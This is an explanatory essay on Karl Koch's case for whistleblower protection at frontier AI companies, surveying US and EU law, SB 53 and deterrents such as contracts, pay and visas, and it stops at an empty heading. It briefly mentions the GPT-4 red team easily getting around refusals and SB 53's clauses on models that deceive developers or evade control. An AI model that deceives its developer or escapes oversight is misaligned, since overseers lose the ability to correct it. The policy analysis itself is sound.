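# Karl Koch's case for legal whistleblower protection at frontier AI companies

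## Who Karl Koch is and why he thinks insiders see danger first

Karl Koch is the founder and managing director of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports people at frontier AI companies who want to raise a safety concern. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose models. A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, usually their own employer, to a person who might be able to stop it. Koch wants the law to protect whistleblowers even when they report something dangerous but legal.

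Koch makes this case in interviews and in papers with co-authors, most often Abra Ganz, an AI policy researcher. The interviews cover more topics and include some reasoning that isn't in the papers.

### From arms races to whistleblowing

Koch took up the subject early but went into business before returning to it. In CEMS's *Karl Koch*, a profile by the business-school alliance where he studied, he recalls doing volunteer research in late 2016 for the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford centre that studied large-scale risks to humanity. He looked for historical examples of people speeding up a technology that makes the world safer relative to one that creates risk. He then worked as a management consultant in Hong Kong and started a software business, which he sold in 2023. He told CEMS that he had expected advanced AI to take longer and thought business skills would be more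 useful once the field moved from theory to practice.

In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Koch tells host Nathan Labenz that AIWI grew out of a worry about arms races. A company might be willing to slow down for safety if it knew its rivals were slowing down too, but it can't know, because rivals keep their training runs and test results private. Promises to be careful are then easy to make and break, so nobody has much reason to rely on them. Companies that compete for years are in what game theorists call a repeated game, where cooperation can last if each player sees what the others did last round and responds. When companies can't see what their rivals are doing, they lose most of the incentive to cooperate.

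Koch considered two ways to restore some of it: tracing the computing power that companies use, which other people took up, and whistleblowing. A company that plans to break a promise quietly has to consider that any employee who knows might report it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, apply the same reasoning to governments. A country that signs an agreement to restrain AI development could gain by cheating while others comply, and an international whistleblower programme would raise its chance of getting caught.

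Most of AI companies' safety promises are voluntary, so an employee who exposes a broken one may not be exposing a crime. The arms-race argument therefore works for companies only if the law also protects employees who report conduct that isn't criminal, and Koch came to roughly that view.

He and his colleagues spent much of 2024 on research and, by his count, talked to 170 governance researchers and some insiders. An insider here is anyone with non-public knowledge of a frontier company's work, including contractors and outside evaluators. Late that year the organisation, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion, a service for people who aren't sure whether what they have seen is a problem. It developed the service with a former OpenAI whistleblower. An insider sends a question through an anonymous online tool, without naming an employer or sharing confidential information. AIWI helps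 the insider sharpen the question and choose independent experts, then sends them the question and passes back their answers. If the concern remains, AIWI connects the insider to a lawyer who works for free.

### What protection does, and where reports go

Whistleblower protection is a branch of employment law. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025), whose five authors include Ganz and Koch, explains that this law bars employers from punishing workers for certain reports and from adopting policies that stop workers making them. The worker usually needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true. A report covered by this law is called a protected disclosure, and punishment for making one, from dismissal to a poor performance review, is called retaliation.

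Reports travel through three channels:

- **Internal:** to a manager, the board or a company hotline.
- **External:** to a government body, such as a regulator.
- **Public:** to the press or anyone else outside.

Most whistleblowing cases start inside the organisation, Koch told The Cognitive Revolution, although people tend to associate whistleblowing with going public and with Edward Snowden. According to figures he cited from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, more than 70% of the people who came to it had first raised the matter internally. Beri and Baker found a weaker version of this pattern in 30 well-known cases from many industries. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report to an outsider.

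Koch argues that an employee can become a whistleblower without noticing. Raising a worry with a manager who disagrees, then going one level up, feels like ordinary work, but it may already be whistleblowing, and a resentful manager may already be able to retaliate.

### The argument in premises

Put together from the interviews and joint papers, the case for new law runs like this:

1. Insiders often see a serious danger at a frontier AI company before regulators or the public can.
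2. Most whistleblower law protects people who report something illegal, and much of what could go wrong in AI breaks no law.
3. Contracts, pay and fear of retaliation deter insiders from reporting the rest.
4. Therefore new law should protect insiders who report serious dangers, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

The conclusion also requires that whoever receives a report can act on it, though this isn't on the list. Ganz and Koch (2026) accept this in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, where they call an agency with the power to act "equally important".

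Koch's argument depends heavily on Premise 1, that insiders see danger first. If regulators or outside testers could see the same dangers just as early, the gaps in the law would matter much less.

### Why insiders might see it first

Koch's simplest reason is that outsiders know little. Wilson and colleagues blame the pace of AI progress, how hard it is to see why a model behaves as it does, the shortage of technical staff in government, and mistrust between Washington and Silicon Valley. Understanding a system's risks often takes close familiarity with it, and most people with that familiarity work for the company that built it.

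This is plausible, but the shortage of technical staff in government also means that an agency may not understand a report about a problem in a model that it couldn't have spotted itself. Koch recognized this difficulty when he asked Labenz to imagine a researcher who studies the inner workings of models, is confused by something, and has to explain it to a state attorney general.

His argument from internal deployment seems stronger. Companies use new models for their own work before they release them, and often before outside testers get access. In August 2025 Koch said outsiders had no way to examine this use. He also described a frontier company, which he did not name, whose monitoring for misuse was broken for three to four weeks after a major release. The story is second-hand and nobody can check it, but it illustrates the kind of fact he has in mind, because a customer using the model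 during those weeks would not have noticed the failure.

Koch also calls whistleblowing a "catch-all". An employee can report whatever turns up, while a regulation or standard test covers only the risks its writers thought of. That matters more in a field where experts disagree about which risks are serious. But the employee has to judge, without much guidance, whether something strange is dangerous. Koch recalled a senior safety specialist at a frontier company who said their own difficulty in judging severity was an extremely high barrier to speaking up. Junior staff often rated that barrier lower. So the claim that insiders see danger first is fairly safe if it means that they get the relevant facts first, but much less safe if it means that they can tell what those facts mean.

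Koch guessed that a few thousand core insiders worldwide would face such a decision before AI surpasses humans altogether, along with many more people on the fringes, at evaluation firms and suppliers. He said the truly critical cases might number "in the dozens". Both estimates were off the cuff. If they are roughly right, nobody will have good statistics on AI whistleblowing in time to base a law on them, and the evidence will have to come from individual cases and other industries.

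### Labenz and the GPT-4 red team

The interviewer, Labenz, was himself an example of the insiders Koch describes. He has donated to AIWI and helped it raise money, so he isn't neutral, but his account partly supports Koch's argument and partly weakens it.

In late 2022 Labenz got early access to GPT-4 as an OpenAI customer. Startled by the leap in ability, he asked whether there was a safety review and joined the "red team", a group of outsiders who try to make a model misbehave before release. The team had about two dozen people and received little guidance and no feedback. OpenAI then supplied a version that it expected to refuse a list of harmful requests, but Labenz found the refusals trivially easy to get around. He did not think GPT-4 itself was very dangerous, but he worried that the models were improving quickly while the safeguards, as far as he could tell, were not.

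OpenAI's staff would not tell Labenz whether there was a launch date or a safety standard that the model had to meet first. He consulted friends in AI safety, one of whom suggested going to the board, so he took his concerns to a board member. The board member was confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it, which did not reassure Labenz. OpenAI soon removed him from the programme for discussing the work with outsiders, which he acknowledges doing. He also says OpenAI hinted that its future dealings with METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, might depend on whether METR worked with people OpenAI could trust.

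Then ChatGPT came out with a weaker model and better controls than Labenz had seen. It turned out that OpenAI was releasing the weaker system first to work out problems before it released GPT-4. Labenz says the company's refusal to answer his questions had given him an impression "way worse actually than the underlying reality."

Labenz did see GPT-4 months before the public, as premise 1 predicts. But he misjudged the company's preparations because he saw one part of the project and nobody would show him the rest. An employee on a single team at a secretive company could easily make the same mistake. This looks to me like a better argument for Third Opinion than for the claim that insiders know best. Labenz partly makes that argument himself, since he thinks confidential advice might have helped him avoid the conversations that OpenAI held against him. However, only OpenAI, not outside experts,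 could have told him about its launch plans.

### The 40% figure

As evidence from other industries, Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections surface 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a law review article, which took its numbers from a 2017 newspaper story. The numbers probably come from the *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. A summary by an accounting firm, Meaden & Moore's *ACFE Report*, has the matching numbers, with tips uncovering 39.1% of the frauds and internal audits 16.5%.

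But those tips came from customers, vendors and other outsiders as well as employees. The law review article called them "employee tips", and Ganz and Koch then credited the result to whistleblower protections, though the original figure measures neither employee tips alone nor the effect of those protections.

The newest edition, ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), allows a fairer comparison. Tips uncovered 43% of frauds and internal audits 15%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips uncovered about 24% of all frauds, or about 30% if every anonymous tip also came from an employee. That is still about 1.6 to 2 times the share uncovered by internal audits, compared with the 2.4 times that the guide's numbers imply.

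Even the corrected figure is limited evidence about AI. ACFE asked fraud examiners about the largest case each had investigated, and counted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who did it. The percentages are therefore shares of detected fraud, not of all fraud. Every case was also a fraud against the employer, so the employer had reason to want it reported. An AI company may very much not want to hear from an employee that its new model is unsafe to release, and the two sides may never agree on whether the employee was right.

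The same report also compares how long frauds ran before they were detected, which bears on whether insiders see danger first. Frauds uncovered by a tip had typically run for 12 months, the same as those caught by internal audits. Automated transaction monitoring found frauds after 7 months, and surveillance found them after 6. Tips catch many frauds, but not especially quickly, and 12 months is a long time in AI.

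Beri and Baker come closer to Koch's subject, since the whistleblowers they studied mostly accused organisations of wrongdoing, and a fifth of the cases involved safety violations. At least 90% were insiders. But Beri and Baker drew their 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers, and people generally reserve that word for insiders, so the figure was bound to be high. They also warn that the sample includes only successful reports. The cases show that insiders can expose safety problems, but not how often outsiders would have found the same problems anyway.

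### Could outside evaluators do the job?

Outside testing had already improved a good deal by the time Koch gave that interview. On The Cognitive Revolution, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-5, Labenz gave the company substantial credit for a much larger and better-informed red team than the one he had joined. METR could now read the model's written reasoning, and Labenz believed that Apollo, another outside tester, could too. Neither had been able to do this with some earlier models. OpenAI had also told METR some details of how it made the model, which let METR draw firmer conclusions than its tests alone would have allowed. Koch recalled reading that METR had four weeks with the model before launch.

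The next step would be to embed evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, which is a serious challenge to premise 1. Embedded evaluators would have technical skill, and looking for problems would be their job, so nobody would have to risk a career to start an inquiry. They might also be able to observe how the company uses its models internally, which would close the gap that Koch thinks matters most. He said METR had tried to extrapolate from its tests to what happens during internal use, but could not look at that use directly.

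The company would still decide whether to grant access. Koch pointed out in 2025 that evaluators are formally independent, but a company can decline to work with them again. Labenz's story about METR illustrates how that pressure might feel. A small team of evaluators would also miss things that employees come across in their work, and any scope agreed in advance would leave out whatever nobody thought to include. Ganz and Koch want the law to cover evaluators because an evaluator with inside access is an insider too, with secrets to keep and a position to lose.

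So embedded evaluators would probably reduce the dependence on employees, perhaps by a lot if companies gave them broad and lasting access. They would do less to answer the catch-all argument. The show notes to Future of Life Institute's *What Happens When Insiders Sound the Alarm on AI?*, another interview with Koch, describe whistleblowing as a backstop for when oversight fails, and that description would still apply if oversight improved.

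### Scandals in plain view

Labenz raised a different objection with Koch. An insider might see the danger first and report it, only for nobody to care. His example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok had publicly called itself Hitler. The company then launched the next version on a livestream without mentioning the episode, and reports followed that the new model looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions. Little seemed to happen even though all of this was public, which is a reason to doubt that a leaked scandal would have more effect.

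Koch called it a tough question. He thought people had already made up their minds about xAI, and that the same behaviour from ChatGPT would have been a bigger story. He also thought the few dozen critical disclosures he has in mind would be far more serious than an offensive chatbot, and he asked whether anyone would rather not know. He argued that companies that expect their misconduct to come out should behave better, though he granted that this takes some faith in democratic institutions. He agreed that whistleblowers can't carry the whole burden.

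Some evidence supports the claim about deterrence. Chicago Booth Review describes research by a scholar named Lee, who found that exposure to state whistleblower laws cut a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7 percent, and that the SEC's programme had a similar effect. Fraud by companies is closer to Koch's worry than theft by employees is. But accounting fraud is illegal, the SEC can punish it, and the laws Lee studied pay whistleblowers for successful tips. An AI company that takes a lawful risk with a new model faces embarrassment if word gets out, but no comparable penalty, and xAI seems to have survived such embarrassment.

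## What existing law protects and what it leaves out

Koch's second premise is that most whistleblower law allows a company to punish an employee for a leak unless the employee reported something illegal.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company finds that a model in internal use gives real help with making a dangerous pathogen. The engineer tells a manager, but the company is busy with a launch and puts off the fix for months. Nobody breaks a law. The engineer now wants to tell the government. Whether the company could legally fire them for it depends mostly on where the engineer works and, in California, on what their job is.

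### California's general rule

The Institute for Law & AI, in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, ranks California's general whistleblower law as the most important one for people who build frontier models, because most of them work in the state. That law, *Section 1102.5* (2024) of the California Labor Code, applies in every industry. It bars an employer from punishing an employee who reports a violation of any statute, rule or regulation to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

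The employee doesn't have to be right, but must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation. The pathogen engineer doesn't think anyone has broken a law, so this section wouldn't stop the company from firing the engineer for calling the state, or even for the first conversation with the manager. The Institute for Law & AI reaches the same conclusion about a very similar case, in which a company releases a model after its own tests show that the model could help someone make bioweapons.

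Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against employees who disclose trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets confidentially to an official or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the engineer's evidence includes details of how the company trained the model, the engineer could be sued as well as fired for handing it over.

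### States and industries that protect reports of danger

The same engineer would be much better protected in New York. Section 740 of the New York Labor Law prohibits employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of law or anything the employer does that the employee reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public ...". The danger provision fits the pathogen case well. Independent contractors and former employees get the same protection.

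Before going to a government body, the employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. An engineer who has told a manager and waited for months has probably met this condition. It doesn't apply if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. The section covers reports to supervisors and public bodies, including legislators, but not to the press.

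New York used to have the kind of rule Koch objects to. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), a state appeals court upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's claim and restated that section 740, the state's whistleblower law, required proof of an actual violation. The law therefore didn't protect employees who reasonably but mistakenly believed a violation had occurred. The legislature has since replaced that text. The RAISE Act, the frontier AI law New York passed in late 2025, leaves whistleblower protection to section 740, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet.

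Other laws also protect reports of hazards that break no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, point to Illinois's statute, the law for federal government employees, and a railroad law that protects good-faith reports of a hazardous condition. The San Francisco Public Press found the same protection in the federal laws for aviation and motor vehicles.

Koch's premise is too broad for whistleblower law in general, but until 2026 it was accurate for the statute that covers most frontier AI staff. The exceptions support his conclusion, because they show that it is normal for legislatures to protect people who report dangers that break no law.

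### Could the courts already protect the engineer?

Employees also have some protection outside statutes. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with a "public policy exception", which lets a fired employee sue if the firing violates an established public policy. They doubt that it would help AI staff much, because courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statutory violation.

Others are more optimistic. Luskin (2025), who studies technology policy at Princeton, argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that California's exception is already good and gives AI employees there "significant rights". Gantt, a Harvard law student, also thinks an employee fired for disclosing a serious risk might win such a case.

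In the pathogen example, the engineer's lawyer might argue that laws against biological weapons express a clear public policy, and that firing someone for trying to keep such weapons out of people's hands violates that policy. The company's lawyer would reply that nobody at the company made a weapon or helped anyone make one. The Institute for Law & AI considers the outcome of such cases hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help, because so much depends on how the court applies the doctrine to the facts of the case.

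That unpredictability is a problem even if the optimists are right about the law. The engineer has to decide whether to speak without knowing how a court would rule, and a decent chance of winning a lawsuit later isn't much reassurance. The exception also mainly helps people who have lost their jobs, so an engineer who kept theirs but got a bad performance review or a worse assignment might have no claim.

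### Broken safety promises as securities fraud

Two federal laws protect whistleblowers in finance, and AI employees have tried to use them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report suspected mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, fraud against shareholders, or breaches of SEC rules. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, employees can report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The act applies to companies that have registered securities or must file reports with the SEC, and to subsidiaries included in those companies' accounts. It therefore covers Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, but not a company that is still private and has no duty to file with the SEC.

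The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the SEC and offers rewards for original information that leads to successful enforcement. As Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court to Whistleblowers* (2018) explains, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that an employee who hasn't gone to the SEC can't use the act's protection against retaliation. So Dodd-Frank doesn't cover the internal report that usually comes first.

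Neither act covers a pathogen risk as such. The workaround is to describe the danger as a fraud on investors. Suppose the company has publicly promised to restrict any model that can help with biological weapons until it has fixed the problem, and investors put in money partly because they believe this. Managers then leave the model in use without fixing the problem or retracting the promise. If the promise mattered enough to investors, the company may have misled them, and the engineer can report that to the SEC as a suspected securities violation.

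OpenAI employees made a complaint of this kind in July 2024. According to Wilson and colleagues, the employees alleged that by failing to meet its public safety commitments, the company had misrepresented or omitted facts that mattered to investors. They also challenged OpenAI's restrictive employment contracts, a more conventional use of SEC rules.

The flaw, as Wilson and colleagues point out, is that a company that made no promises hasn't misled anyone. The engineer would have a case against a company with an ambitious safety policy but not against a reckless rival that had published no policy, even if both had the same model and the same delay. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. Bullock and Arnold made a similar objection when California's expert group on frontier AI seemed to suggest protecting reports of risk only if the conduct also violated company policy. They warned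 that such a rule would discourage strong policies.

Even when there is a promise, the law fits the concern poorly, because an engineer worried about a pathogen has to persuade a financial regulator that investors would have cared.

### How far SB 53 closes the gap

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, changes the engineer's position in two ways.

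Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code already protects any California employee who reports a violation of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives frontier developers new legal duties, so that protection also covers employees who report violations of those duties. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that covers risks from internal use.

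This covers some of the same cases as the securities-fraud workaround, whether or not investors are involved. If the engineer's employer is a large developer and its framework commits it to restricting a model like this one, the delay may break the law, and any employee could report it. A large developer also can't avoid the problem by publishing no framework. But the statute lets the company decide most of what the framework says, so its commitments can be vague enough to be hard to break.

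The second change is the most relevant to Koch's argument because it protects reports of danger even when there is no violation. It applies only to "covered employees", defined in the statute as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

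A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
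- evade the control of its developer or user

The pathogen case probably qualifies because it involves a biological weapon, an outbreak could easily harm more than 50 people, and the definition covers a developer's own use of a model as well as its release. The statute excludes information available elsewhere, and the company might argue that the model only repeated such information, so the engineer would need some reason to think the model provided more than that.

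Whether the engineer qualifies is less clear, and a court may have to decide. Someone who tests models for biological risks almost certainly does, but someone who builds coding tools and found the problem by accident may not, even with the same evidence. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team.

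The employer must also qualify. A frontier developer is one that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may well have met these thresholds since.

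SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger with reasonable cause to believe it exists, even without proof or prior harm. Some criticism of the law overlooks this. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, and quoted a campaigner who thought a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The critics seem to have confused the dangers that a covered employee may report with the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. That list only helps to define who is covered.

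The threshold is still difficult to apply, because an employee who finds it hard to tell whether a strange result is dangerous at all will find it harder to say whether it could kill more than 50 people in one incident. Some serious dangers also don't fit the categories. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, its comments on the first draft, Koch's AI Whistleblower Initiative gave the example of a model that mismanages an electricity grid, though it still supported the bill.

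*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July draft, shows that any employee could then have reported a catastrophic risk, though the threshold was higher, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments in early September restricted these reports to covered employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the San Francisco Public Press, arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets.

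That concern is reasonable, but limiting reports by job title is a crude way to address it. The law already restricts outside reports to government recipients and exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. If Koch is roughly right about how few core insiders there are, an overwhelming number of reports also seems unlikely.

### Who has to give the warning?

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, welcome the law but think "the heaviest responsibility falls on the wrong shoulders". A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. They argue that if the company later discovers a new danger, it generally has no duty to report the specifics or address the danger until harm has occurred. That leaves the warning to employees, who may lose their jobs for giving it.

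The statute mostly supports this, with two qualifications. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even when nobody has been hurt. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The pathogen finding might appear in one of these summaries, but the engineer can't count on it, because the company writes them and can propose another reasonable schedule.

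Ganz and Koch hope that, with good implementation, companies will report risks themselves and employees will rarely need to. They think the Office of Emergency Services can specify what the required assessments contain, and that detailed requirements would force companies to disclose the risks. This may be optimistic, because the statute requires the office to set up a mechanism for receiving summaries but doesn't expressly let it dictate how companies assess risk. The office could perhaps ask detailed questions on its forms, and a company that answered them falsely would break the law.

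They also hope that the attorney general will have to build expertise in AI to understand the reports. By the time they wrote, the attorney general's office had already announced that it was hiring an AI expert. But even with that expertise, the office's powers would be unclear. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course. The attorney general can pass the engineer's report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the model could stay in use even if the engineer is fully protected.

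The civil penalty for retaliation is also low, at most $10,000 per employee for each violation, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the Act's transparency rules. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because once a covered employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

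### The European alternative

The EU also requires the reported conduct to be illegal, but it outlaws more conduct. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. Article 87 of the AI Act, *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), extends the directive to breaches of that act. This extension was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

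The EU amended the AI Act a few days before the act's general application date, which governs Article 87, but left that date unchanged. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a delay for high-risk AI systems, a separate category. Goodwin's *EU AI Act Transparency Obligations Now in Force* (2026) confirms that other provisions tied to the general date took effect. However, the EU's whistleblower directive works through each country's own law. In a guide to the EU rules, Koch and Koivula, a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, warned that some countries might be slow to apply the directive to AI.

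The directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, provided EU law governs the working relationship. They need only reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach. Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some public disclosures, for instance when there is imminent danger to the public or when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

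The engineer in the pathogen example could fairly argue, if employed under an EU contract, that the delay was a breach. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that companies with the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological ones. But the model in the example is used only internally, and Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise solely from internal deployment. This gap is important because outsiders can see little of internal use.

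Unlike California, the EU has a specialist body for whistleblowers to report to. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened a whistleblowing channel in November 2025. People who work with model providers can use it to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. AIWI praised the channel's confidentiality rules in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), but it had advised on the channel's policies and acknowledged that it couldn't verify how they work in practice.

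The EU AI Office has been able to investigate and penalise providers of general-purpose models since August 2. A whistleblower's report may first lead to quiet talks with the provider, because the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

An engineer in California can also use the AI Office's channel, and Ganz and Koch expect that some Americans might do so if they have no expert body at home. The directive wouldn't protect them against retaliation, and SB 53 doesn't list the AI Office among the recipients for reports of danger. AIWI suggests that some could gain protection through a separate SEC procedure if their information shows that the company materially misled shareholders. Otherwise they would depend mainly on the AI Office keeping their identity secret.

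## What keeps insiders silent

Koch's third premise is that contracts, pay and fear of retaliation keep insiders quiet. Even a law that protected every report of serious danger would do little if insiders were too frightened or unsure to use it. He and his co-authors propose legal remedies for most of these deterrents, chiefly as amendments to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA). This federal bill, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers or violations.

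### Contracts

When Daniel Kokotajlo left his research job at OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising it for life. He refused, even though he risked losing equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the equity at nearly $2 million, while Gantt puts it at about $1.7 million.

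Kokotajlo didn't advertise his refusal. Labenz recalled on The Cognitive Revolution that it came out gradually, through a comment on a blog post and other people's questions. He thought this was partly why people took Kokotajlo so seriously. After press coverage, OpenAI dropped the agreements.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. The signatories objected that confidentiality agreements, which forbid sharing company information, let staff raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. They wanted an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and independent organisations.

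A month later, OpenAI employees filed a complaint with the SEC that alleged securities fraud and also objected to the company's contracts. According to Wilson and colleagues, the complaint alleged that the contracts required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers. The employees argued that this violated SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to stop people reporting possible violations to the agency. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

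OpenAI has said that it does not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues point out that this statement may not rule out punishing people who make them, and doesn't seem to cover disclosures to Congress.

The AWPA would already stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. But the engineer who found the pathogen problem would have to know that before speaking and be willing to test it in court. One employee who answered an AIWI survey knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached agreements with the company. It made no difference to that employee whether a court would have enforced those agreements. A company therefore has some reason to leave an unenforceable clause in its contracts, since doing so has almost no downside and may still keep employees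 silent.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a paper Koch and Ganz co-wrote, proposes banning the clause itself. The proposed amendment would forbid employers to impede or discourage protected reports, including by keeping a contract that a person could reasonably read as restricting such reports. It is modelled on Rule 21F-17, under which the SEC can act against a company without showing that its contract silenced anyone. California's SB 53 similarly bars contracts that would prevent the few employees it covers from making protected disclosures.

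This is a sensible fix, but Rule 21F-17 was already in force when OpenAI used its contracts, so if the complaint is right, the rule didn't deter the company. A copy of the rule would need someone to enforce it, and the AWPA as introduced contains no fines, which Gitau and colleagues also want to change.

The ban would also cover only reports that the act protects, but Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public. OpenAI could have exempted reports to officials and still asked him to give up public criticism in return for his equity. Gitau and colleagues would separately protect some public disclosures, but only if other channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious.

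### Pay

Frontier AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which employees receive in stages and can sell only at certain times. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which the median total pay of Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it, or about $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. A remedy limited to salary would leave that much unpaid for every year a dismissed engineer was out of work.

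The AWPA, however, offers double back pay. Twice the salary portion would be $479,000 to $624,000 a year, or 86 to 112% of full pay, which would roughly make up for the missing equity. Gitau and colleagues describe a remedy that covers only 20 to 30% of the real loss, much less than their own annual figures imply.

The estimate is more plausible for someone whose equity has grown in value. Suppose an engineer earns $280,000 a year in salary and was promised another $280,000 a year in equity, which has since tripled in value. If the company fires them with two years of equity still to come, they lose $560,000 in salary and about $1.7 million in equity over those two years. Double back pay on salary alone would cover half of the total.

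The law is unsettled on whether whistleblowers can recover lost equity. Gitau and colleagues think the AWPA as drafted would probably allow it, but courts have treated such losses as speculative, and one recently held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages. The proposed amendment would state that back pay includes equity, so employees would not have to risk theirs on how a court might rule. It would also make retaliation more expensive. Gitau and colleagues note that a payout of $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

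But the employee gets the money only after winning. Koch recalled that Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, had to find about $400,000 for legal costs, and said many retaliation claims last five years or more. Wilson and colleagues cite a Boeing whistleblower whose complaint took federal investigators nearly four years. An engineer whose savings are mostly in equity they can't yet sell may not be able to wait that long.

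### Visas

For an employee on a work visa, such as an H-1B, losing a job can also mean leaving the country. The employer sponsors the visa, so dismissal may uproot a family and wipe out years of progress towards permanent residency. Ganz and Koch write that a large share of the AI workforce are non-citizens, though they give no figure. The AWPA bans many kinds of retaliation but doesn't mention immigration status.

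Gitau and colleagues would treat an employer's withdrawal of a visa petition, or failure to renew it, as retaliation if the reason was a protected disclosure. An employee who could credibly show that they had lost their immigration status this way, or were about to, would get permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years. The government could renew both while the complaint was pending. The employee wouldn't have to win first, which is essential because a victory several years later is little use to someone who has already had to leave the country.

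Ganz and Koch suggest a different test in their guide for legislators, which would grant an employee temporary lawful presence if there was reasonable cause to believe that the reported behaviour had occurred. That seems worse for Koch's purposes because it depends on what the company did before the report, not on whether it retaliated. An employee who had honestly reported an uncertain danger might fail the test.

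Either version would ask a nervous visa holder to rely on the immigration authorities when they are especially vulnerable. Gitau and colleagues cite the POWER Act as a precedent, but that is also only a proposal, so nobody knows how well such a scheme would work. It would probably make the risk more bearable for some people, but most of the risk would remain.

### Proving retaliation

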